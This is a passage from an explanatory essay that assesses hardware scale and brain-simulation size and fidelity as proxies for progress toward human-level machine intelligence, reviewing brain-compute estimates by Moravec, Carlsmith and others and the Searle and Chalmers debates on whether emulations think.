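# Hardware scale and brain-simulation fidelity as measures of progress toward human-level machine intelligence

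## The two measures and what a good proxy would have to do

A machine has human-level intelligence if it can do the range of mental work people can do, about as well as they do it. Researchers have no instrument for measuring how close a machine is to that level, and no agreed unit of intelligence. People have therefore relied on proxies, which are easily measured stand-ins for something hard to measure. Two have been used for decades. One is hardware scale, meaning how much computing power exists or how much of it goes into a machine. The other is brain simulation, meaning how large or how faithful computer models of brains have become.

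Both measures are appealing because operations per second and simulated neurons are easy to count, and both counts have grown steadily. People can also extend a rising curve until it reaches some figure for the human brain, as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, both early users of the hardware measure, did. The simulation measure has since gained a similar appeal from simulations with about as many neurons as a whole human brain. Whether either count tracks machine intelligence depends a good deal on exactly what is being counted.

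### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. Incoming signals arrive mostly on its branches and change the voltage across its membrane. When the voltage climbs high enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down an output fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. The gaps at these junctions are 20 to 30 nanometres wide, according to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes those strengths. Neuroscientists regard this change as a main basis of learning.

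The usual totals for a human brain are about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, or a little over a thousand synapses per neuron. Both totals are rough estimates. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the neuron figure to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculates that four brains can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five female brains, using the same counting technique, gave 61 to 73 billion. The synapse total is also a round number, and the ratio of synapses to neurons varies with the tissue. In a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, the largest piece of mouse brain to be densely reconstructed, software detected 523 million synapses for about 120,000 neurons, or more than four thousand per neuron (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

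### What "hardware scale" can mean

Much scientific and AI computing consists of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on regulating AI by the computing it uses, gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a processor for AI work that can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week at full speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model, which means adjusting its numerical parameters until it does well on a large body of data.

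"Hardware scale" can mean any of three quantities. One is the speed of the world's fastest computer. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a standard linear algebra problem. In November 2026 the leader was LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, which reached 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

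The price of computing determines what a laboratory with a fixed budget can do, however powerful the record machine is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the performance bought by an average dollar spent on AI chips rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. It hardly grew until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

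Hardware scale can also mean the compute used to train a single AI model. For leading language models, this has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). The largest known training run in its research summary is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. About 50,000 A100 chips running at full speed would take a year to do that much computation.

These quantities diverge quickly. Over five years, a 49% annual improvement means a dollar buys about seven times as much computing, while fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by about three thousand. Most of the growth in training compute has therefore come from developers spending more, and a forecaster who followed price alone would have missed most of it. The total stock of computing is also a poor guide to how much goes into any one model. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced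 AI developers together probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute, with much of the rest going to cloud customers and to uses such as recommender systems.

### Size and fidelity in brain simulation

A brain simulation is a computer model of neural activity. Its size and fidelity can increase separately. Size is the number of simulated neurons and synapses. Fidelity is how closely the simulation matches a real brain in its wiring, the behaviour of its neurons, its learning and the resulting behaviour.

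The simplest neuron in common use for large simulations is a point neuron, one without shape or branches. In the standard version, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a single equation governs its voltage V:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back toward its resting value at a pace set by the time constant τ. The second is the input current I(t) multiplied by the membrane's resistance R, which pushes the voltage up. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and sets V to a reset value. The spike then gives each receiving neuron a small push, whose size depends on the strength of the synapse.

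A model neuron might rest and reset at −65 millivolts, with a threshold of −50 millivolts and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A steady input that would raise the voltage by only 10 millivolts never makes it fire, because the leak balances the input before the voltage reaches the threshold. An input strong enough to raise the voltage by 20 millivolts produces a spike about every 28 milliseconds, and one strong enough for 30 millivolts produces a spike about every 14. The model reproduces the threshold and the rise in firing rate with input, but very little else about the cell.

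A biophysically detailed model divides a neuron's branches into many small compartments. Each compartment has its own voltage and its own ion channels, the pores in the membrane that open and close to let charged atoms through, and current flows between neighbouring compartments. Spikes arise from the channels, without a separate firing rule, and an input's effect depends on where on the branches it lands. This detail requires more computing. For a mouse neuron, Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s, based on point neurons and neurons of five compartments. Detailed models also need far more data. Schons notes that one detailed neuron can easily have 50,000 free parameters, often more than the available recordings can determine, so several incompatible settings may fit equally well.

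Detail therefore doesn't guarantee fidelity, because a modeller can give every neuron thousands of compartments and still guess at the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models separately on several features, some of which appear below in shortened form.

| Feature | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Statistical rules drawn from biological data | Complete, verified connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which) |
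| Neurons | Units that do not spike | Point neurons | Neurons with compartments |
| Learning | Fixed connections | Some change in synapse strength | Growth and pruning of connections |
| Chemical signals that adjust whole circuits | None | One or several | Interacting systems with feedback |

These grades don't depend on how many neurons the model contains. With point neurons and random wiring, a team can enlarge a simulation just by adding computers. To earn a higher grade, it needs microscopes, recordings from living animals and years of checking.

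The term "brain emulation" relies on the same distinction. An emulation is a model meant to match a particular brain's components and internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, so that it behaves as the brain does and for the same reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "simulation" for a model that reproduces outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Neuroscientists mostly use "simulation" more loosely, for any computer model of neural activity, whether or not it matches a real brain, and the record of large simulations makes sense only if the word is read this way. A model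 can have all the parts that Zanichelli and colleagues require of an emulation and still predict the real brain's activity badly, so they treat faithfulness as a separate quantity to measure.

### Three claims that often run together

"Human-level AI depends on hardware" can mean that enough computing power is necessary, that it is sufficient, or that its growth tracks progress. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

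Few people dispute that human-level machine intelligence requires some amount of computing. The claim becomes interesting only when someone names the amount, and a machine that reached human level with less would refute it. The sufficiency claim is much stronger. It is the claim that once the hardware exists, human-level machines will soon follow, because the right software is easy to find or because large amounts of computing help people find it. Years of ample hardware without such machines would count against it. The tracking claim is that machines with more computing behind them should be nearer to human ability, by a roughly predictable amount. It involves no threshold, so it could be true even if nobody ever learned how much computing is enough.

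A perfect emulation of a human brain would be sufficient for human-level intelligence almost by definition, provided that intelligence depends only on the dynamics the emulation copies. It does not seem to be necessary, since language models already outdo people at many cognitive tasks with an architecture very unlike a brain's, as Schons points out. Even if a perfect copy would be sufficient, a model with half the neurons, or with all of them wired at random, is not necessarily halfway to human-level intelligence.

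Researchers in the field do not think that enough hardware would deliver the emulation, although people often link the two measures by assuming it would. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that even with vastly more computing power, scientists might still have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release. For simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the speed of links between processors as the main hardware limits, ahead of processing power. They consider the shortage of data more fundamental than these limits.

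### Four tests for a proxy

A good proxy has to rise with its target, both across machines at a given moment and over the years. Comparing machines at a given moment matters because almost any two things that grow over time will appear related. The total amount a child has eaten since birth rises with the child's reading ability, but it is a poor measure of reading. Training compute has better support. Heim and Koessler cite scaling laws, which are measured relations between the compute used to train a model and its prediction error, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. The equivalent evidence for brain simulations would be that larger or more faithful models can do more.

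People must also know in advance which level of the proxy matters. A thermometer is little help in predicting when water will boil for someone who does not know the boiling point. For hardware, the unknown is how much computing power human-level intelligence requires, which many have tried to estimate from the brain. The neuron count adds less uncertainty to these estimates than the computing power needed per neuron. Goriely's extremes of 61 and 99 billion neurons differ by a factor of 1.6, while the computing power needed to simulate a single mouse neuron varies by a factor of 13 across just two fairly simple kinds of model. For brain simulation, the unknown is the level of detail required. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

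A good proxy also has to mean the same thing over time. Training compute falls short here because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same result with less of it. Researchers sometimes correct for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen base year. If today's methods need a tenth of the compute that the base year's methods needed, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today counts as 10<sup>26</sup>. Effective compute is closer to what people care about, but it is much harder to measure than a plain count of operations. Work done after the main training run is another complication. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

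Some models now improve their answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, in addition to the computing done in training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in this later computing counts as about a fivefold increase in the main training run (0.7 of an order of magnitude), but warns against relying on it because the benefit varies with the task. Two models with the same training compute may therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

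The fastest machine on the TOP500 list is also no longer a fair indication of the most computing anyone has in one place, as it was thirty years ago. Only 27 new systems entered the list in November 2026, the fewest since it began in 1993. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to new hardware going into AI data centres, most of which never appear in the ranking.

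Finally, a proxy should still work once people aim at it. Many do not, because people find ways to raise the measure without changing what it is meant to track, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Heim and Koessler think training compute holds up fairly well against attempts to keep it low, because with a given method less compute generally yields a less capable model. A developer might try this to stay under the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Measures may hold up less well against attempts to raise them. When LineShine took first place in June 2026, experts told The Express Tribune (2026) that the result might reflect China's wish to show self-sufficiency in computing more than its standing in AI. Neuron counts are even easier to inflate, since a team that wants the largest brain simulation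 can choose the simplest neuron and wire it at random.

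## Estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain

Most estimates of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence start from the human brain, because it is the only working example. These estimates range from about 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>43</sup> operations per second. Most of that spread comes from disagreement about which of the brain's activities a machine would have to reproduce.

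Carlsmith (2020) reviewed these attempts and made his own in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. He consulted more than 30 experts.

### Scaling up from a part of the brain

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, because researchers know roughly what it does. Its output cells send signals to the rest of the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre signals how light varies, over space or time, in one small patch of the image, so in effect the retina detects edges and movement. Robot vision programs do a similar job, and Moravec used them to estimate how much computing that job takes.

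A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, which would take a program a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by that too:

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 \times 10^5 = 10^{14}\ \text{instructions per second}$$

An instruction is not quite the same unit as a FLOP, so comparisons with later figures are loose.

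The last multiplication is the riskiest. In the 1980s Moravec had scaled up the same retina figure by number of neurons instead of by size and got 10<sup>13</sup>, he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Both versions assume that the rest of the brain does about as much work as the retina, per neuron or per cubic centimetre. But the retina is unusual in that information flows through it almost entirely in one direction, and Carlsmith notes that some prominent kinds of processing in neurons' branches don't occur there.

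Moravec's figure of a billion instructions per second for the retina itself may also be too low. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells, and Carlsmith estimates that the more demanding of these networks need 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP/s per cell or more. If a million cells each needed that much, the retina would require 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, since a network that predicts a cell well may be far larger than it needs to be.

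Moravec also checked his total against chess. He estimated that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played the world champion Garry Kasparov almost as an equal, had about a thirtieth of the computing power he attributed to a brain. The check depends on his guess that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth.

Carlsmith collects similar estimates that Kurzweil made from other parts of the brain. One began with a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation needed about 10<sup>8</sup> calculations per second, or 10<sup>4</sup> per neuron, which comes to 10<sup>15</sup> for 100 billion neurons. Another, from work on how people locate sounds, gave 10<sup>14</sup>. In 1999 Kurzweil also multiplied 100 trillion neural connections by 200 calculations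 per second each, which gave 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. In 2005 he allowed up to 10<sup>19</sup> for a simulation detailed enough to capture someone's personality, which is 100,000 times the estimate from sound location.

### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method. It rests on the idea that a process inside a cell matters to thinking only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduces those signals can leave out or summarise everything else. Since most of the signals are spikes arriving at synapses, the core of the calculation is a single multiplication:

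$$\text{FLOP/s} = \text{synapses} \times \text{spikes per synapse per second} \times \text{FLOP per spike}$$

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP for each arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s for the whole brain** | **10<sup>13</sup>** | **10<sup>17</sup>** |

The synapse count and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of 10, and the computation needed per spike by a factor of 100. The estimate of total computing power is the product of these three quantities, so it is uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

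The firing rate is well below the average of about 100 spikes per second that several older estimates assumed. Some neurons can fire faster than that, but the brain does not have enough energy for that to be the average. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. If Lennie were wrong and the true average were 10, the top of the range would rise to 10<sup>18</sup>.

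The low estimate of one FLOP per spike follows the point-neuron model, in which a spike is a single addition to the receiving neuron's voltage. In a real synapse, the effect of a spike unfolds over about 20 milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar estimated that computing it takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith's high estimate of 100 FLOP covers this and allows for things he might have missed.

Carlsmith lists nine earlier authors who, between 1989 and 2017, did versions of the same multiplication and got between 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup>. Their rough agreement offers little reassurance, because they differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they chose, and if the method is wrong, all of their estimates are wrong.

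A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires, which may take significant computing power. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may need to update every neuron each millisecond, while the average synapse receives at most one spike a second. The computing power needed depends heavily on the neuron model, as Carlsmith's figures for 100 billion neurons show.

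| Neuron model | FLOP per millisecond, per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 0.1 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Izhikevich model, a spiking point neuron with two equations | 13 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with ion channels but only one compartment | 1,200 | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Neural network trained to imitate a detailed cortical neuron | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> |
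| The detailed cortical neuron itself | 10<sup>10</sup> (very rough) | 10<sup>24</sup> |

Carlsmith stops at the third row. He thinks even a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron would be more than the brain's tasks require, and believes many computational neuroscientists with a view on the matter would agree. Part of his evidence is that simpler models already predict the behavior of real neurons fairly well. One model of the retina's output cells produced responses that correlated at about 80% with the real ones, while a real cell's responses to repeated showings of the same film correlated with each other at 85 to 90%. But many of the other successes come from tissue in a dish, and good predictions may be easier to achieve than they seem. Carlsmith compares this to predicting the volume and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

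The fourth row is the main evidence for a much higher requirement. Beniaguev and colleagues used a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron to train artificial networks to predict the neuron's output from its inputs. They needed a network seven layers deep. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the simulation, a single hidden layer was enough, so the extra difficulty seemed to come from those receptors.

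Carlsmith gives several reasons for caution about this result. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough, and they required very precise predictions that the brain may not need. A system can also be hard to predict without being able to compute much. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but a hurricane can't be used as a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, in which a living neuron would be taught a task that a network of this size can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple neuron models leave out a great deal.

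Another argument is that a neuron's branches can't add much to the computation required. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then performs one further operation on the sum, which takes 10 FLOP. The total is 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each perform such an operation on 100 inputs before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because the neuron is shaped like a tree, it can't have more of these branch operations than it has inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold. However, this limit depends on the program processing every input at every step. If the program processes inputs only when spikes arrive but must recompute each branch every millisecond, a few hundred branches per neuron could raise the total several hundredfold.

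Learning requires additional computation, and Carlsmith counts the amount among his largest uncertainties because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Simple rules for strengthening and weakening synapses take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The standard method for training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same as for the signal itself, which doesn't change his overall range. He adds nothing for chemical signals that spread slowly through groups of cells, or for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which by one estimate each use about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

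More recent figures for single cells give totals near this range when scaled up to the whole brain. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues gave a figure of 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s for a mouse neuron. If human neurons need as much computation, 86 billion of them would require between 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

### Limits from energy and communication

Physics offers a way to cap the figure without knowing how neurons work. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of energy as heat, which depends only on temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is

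$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. Sandberg, whose 2016 calculation Carlsmith cites, got 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> because he used a smaller minimum energy.

This is a ceiling on the brain's own operations. Applying it to a computer assumes that the computer could do the brain's work with no more FLOP than the brain has bit erasures. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive, and several of the experts he consulted were quite confident in them, but he does not consider the method conclusive. The brain probably operates far below the ceiling. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> times the physical minimum energy. If that were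 true of the whole brain, it would be processing roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> bits per second.

Another approach compares brains and computers by how fast they move information around internally. For computers, this can be measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of lines a computer follows each second while searching a large network of points joined by lines. If neurons are the points and synapses the lines, every spike that reaches a synapse counts as one crossing. *Brain performance in TEPS* (AI Impacts, 2015) put the brain at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS. At 2015 prices, that much communication would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour.

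In the few computers that AI Impacts compared, one TEPS corresponded to roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s. Applying that ratio to the brain gave 0.9 to 33.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, which overlaps the upper part of Carlsmith's range. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both are based on counting spikes at synapses. The TEPS figure equals the product of AI Impacts' estimates of the number of synapses (1.8 to 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup>) and the average firing rate (0.1 to 2 per second). The TEPS method then replaces Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOP per spike with a ratio taken from computers. AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains share that ratio.

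A small flow of information can still involve a large amount of computing. Carlsmith's example is RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long. Finding its two prime factors took about 900 years of processor time, spread over many cores. He doubts that neurons do anything like this, but he did not vet the communication estimates and gives them little role in his conclusion.

### Matching what the brain does or copying how it does it

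Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is required at under 10%. Both judgements assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. They are also subjective, and he warns that his choice of experts may have skewed them toward lower FLOP/s figures.

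In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had instead asked what it would take to run a copy of a human brain in real time at each of several levels of detail.

| What the copy tracks | Number of items | FLOP/s | Storage, in terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 50 |
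| Spiking neurons and their connections | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> | 8,000 |
| Electrical activity in compartments of neurons | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10,000 |
| Small molecules involved in metabolism | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> |
| Proteins | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> |
| States of protein complexes | 10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> |
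| Where those complexes are | 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

The figures rise with the level of detail because there are more items to track and because smaller things change faster, so the program has to update them more often. A spiking network needs 1,000 updates per second, while single molecules need 10<sup>15</sup>. The table gives only orders of magnitude, and one entry appears to be wrong, as Carlsmith points out. Updating 10<sup>15</sup> connections 1,000 times per second, at 10 FLOP per update, takes 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, not 10<sup>18</sup>.

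In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most participants placed the necessary level of detail between spiking neurons and metabolism. Estimates of the computing power needed at those two levels differ by a factor of ten million. The supercomputer LineShine, at 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, would exceed the printed estimate for spiking neurons but not the corrected one. It would need to be about 5,000 times faster to simulate the electrical activity of compartments within neurons.

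Carlsmith compares his question to asking how many bricks are needed to build a bridge across a river. If an old brick bridge already crosses the river, the number of bricks in it is certainly enough, though a better design might use far fewer. Carlsmith was estimating the computing power needed to do what a brain can do, which is like building any bridge that carries the traffic. Sandberg and Bostrom were estimating the computing power needed to replicate the brain itself, which is like building a copy of the old bridge, and a closer copy takes more work. Their higher figures would also apply to intelligence if the added detail affected what a brain can do.

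At the level of spiking neurons, the two questions lead to nearly the same model, and much of the remaining gap between the estimates comes from how often they count computation at each connection. Sandberg and Bostrom count it 1,000 times a second, while Carlsmith counts it only when a spike arrives, at most once a second. This lowers his figure by a factor of 1,000, but he allows up to 100 FLOP each time, compared with their 10, which raises it by up to a factor of ten.

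### From computing power to machine intelligence

Ordinary AI hardware now covers most of Carlsmith's range. Four Nvidia A100 chips exceed 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and about 320 reach 10<sup>17</sup>. In 2020, he cited a chip costing about $10,000 that already performed 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's estimates assume, however, that memory and internal communication are good enough to keep the processors busy. The 8,000 terabytes that Sandberg and Bostrom allow for a spiking network would fill the memory of about 100,000 A100s, at 80 gigabytes each. A program that did the brain's work in some other way might need much less, but four chips would understate the hardware needed to run a brain-like one.

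These figures don't measure how hard it is to develop the software. Moravec and Kurzweil both recognized this and addressed software separately from their hardware estimates. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) claimed that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. Because this claim is about the history of AI, a count of synapses can't support it.

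Training a system requires computing power beyond what is needed to run it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions, ResNet-152, uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go by playing about 5 million games against itself. A computer able to run a human-level system could therefore be much too small to train one. Training also lets forecasters quantify part of the software problem, because it uses computing power and data to produce programs that nobody knows how to write by hand. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his figures as one input to forecasts of this kind.

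The brain estimates are more useful for answering the claim that computers are too weak. This was once a serious objection, and anyone who doubted that human-level AI was near could cite hardware alone. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec rejected the view that the hardware of his day was already sufficient and only ideas were missing. He called it "preposterous for sensing" because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data per second, enough to overwhelm the computers of the time.

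A small laboratory can now obtain 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, so a sceptic who argues that processing power is the obstacle has to defend a requirement well above Carlsmith's range. The sceptic could cite the study by Beniaguev and colleagues, because the 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s figure based on it would take more than three million A100s. Otherwise, the sceptic has to argue that the obstacle is memory, software, training or data. Carlsmith was estimating an amount of computing power that is enough, so a program that needed far less than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would only make the hardware more than sufficient.

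## Whether simulating neurons reproduces cognition

Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for running a copy of a brain apply to human-level intelligence only if the copy would do what the brain does. Some people doubt that even a perfect emulation would really think, but this objection is mostly philosophical and matters little for measuring progress. Others accept that a perfect emulation might think, but deny that today's imperfect simulations are steps toward one, however many neurons they have. This second objection bears directly on whether a neuron count measures progress.

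### Would a perfect emulation think?

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined sitting in a locked room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching some symbols to others by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions about it. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that answer the questions as well as a native speaker would, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

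Critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant.

Other critics proposed a program that simulates the neuron firings at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by imagining a man who operates water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the pipes produce answers in Chinese. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the pattern of firing and lack the physical powers by which brain tissue produces understanding. He added that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave people drenched or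 simulated photosynthesis to make sugar. He accepted that a machine could think if it had an artificial nervous system with the same causal powers as a brain.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does: how it responds to inputs, affects other states and leads to behaviour. If they are right, the material doesn't matter, and the rainstorm is a poor comparison. Reichert, in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, objects that people sometimes treat the comparison as a refutation of functionalism, as if functionalists must be confusing a simulation with the real thing. Some simulations do produce the real thing. A simulated pocket calculator gives correct sums that are as useful as any others. The disagreement is about whether a simulation can reproduce thinking, as it can addition, or only model it, as it does rain.

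In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers asks which properties of a system survive when its materials change but its parts keep interacting in the same pattern. Digestion would not survive, because a stomach would stop breaking down food if its parts were gradually replaced with pieces of metal that interacted in the same way. He argues that belief, learning and perception would survive, because each consists in playing a certain causal role. A program can specify the whole pattern of interaction if each part has a finite number of states that matter, so on his view any machine that truly ran the program would share those mental properties.

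Conscious experience is harder to define by its causal role, so Chalmers gave a separate argument for it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He imagines replacing one of a person's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, then replacing neighbouring neurons one at a time until only chips remain. The person's behaviour never changes, because every chip does its neuron's job.

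If the all-silicon version has no experience, then experience either vanished suddenly or faded as neurons were replaced. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron wiped out everything the person saw or heard. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because the known fundamental laws of nature contain no such jumps. If it faded, someone halfway through the process might watch a basketball game, see the bright red uniforms as a tepid pink, and sincerely insist they were bright red. This person would be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers considers this so implausible that he concludes experience must depend on organisation and not on material, though he does not claim to have proved it.

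The conclusion of the fading qualia argument is weaker than it may sound. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen points out that it would still hold if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the right organisation. He also offers a way to reject the argument, but says the greatest weakness of his response is that it relies on an assumption about the holistic structure of conscious brain activity. In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) takes a position closer to Searle's and argues that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it.

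This dispute is not about performance, since the man in Searle's room gives perfect answers and Chalmers's silicon person behaves exactly as before. Human-level machine intelligence depends on what a machine can do, so a forecaster can leave the dispute open. Chalmers also sets it aside in *The Singularity*, where he measures intelligence by behaviour. The dispute matters much more to someone asking whether an emulation could suffer.

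The replacement argument assumes that a chip or a program can reproduce what a neuron does, and a forecaster needs to know whether it can. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that some neuroscientists think a model of the brain would have to include quantum effects. If they are right, a practical simulation might not behave like a brain at all. Chalmers thinks a finite description is probably enough, because biological functions cannot realistically depend on infinite precision. Experiments can provide evidence on this question, but not on Searle's.

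### What a neuron count leaves out

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can explain a system that processes information, such as a cash register. The highest level is what the system does and why. A cash register adds, because the sum of the prices is what the customer owes. The middle level is the procedure, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. The lowest is the material that carries out the procedure, such as gears or transistors. Two registers can do the same sums by different procedures, or use the same procedure on different materials.

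Marr thought that nobody could understand perception by studying only neurons, just as nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers. A person who knows some aerodynamics can see why feathers and wings have the shapes they do. Moravec could start from the retina because its function was known, but researchers have no comparable account of what most of the brain does.

A simulation of neurons is a model at Marr's lowest level. Its builders must decide what to include, and without a theory of the higher levels they have little basis for the choice. The neuroscientist Jim Olds told IEEE Spectrum that his field lacked a theory to identify the basic unit to model, which could be the neuron, the ion channel or a small part of the synapse. Sejnowski (2010), in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, wrote that simple model neurons may leave out something essential, while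 detailed ones involve a nearly infinite number of details, many of them unknown.

Even with the right unit, a model can have all the right parts and still do nothing useful, as a very small artificial neural network shows. The network should answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It has two middle units, A and B, and an output unit. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by the weight of that input's connection, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.5 for A and the output unit, and 1.5 for B. Five of the six connections have a weight of 1, and the sixth has a weight of −1.

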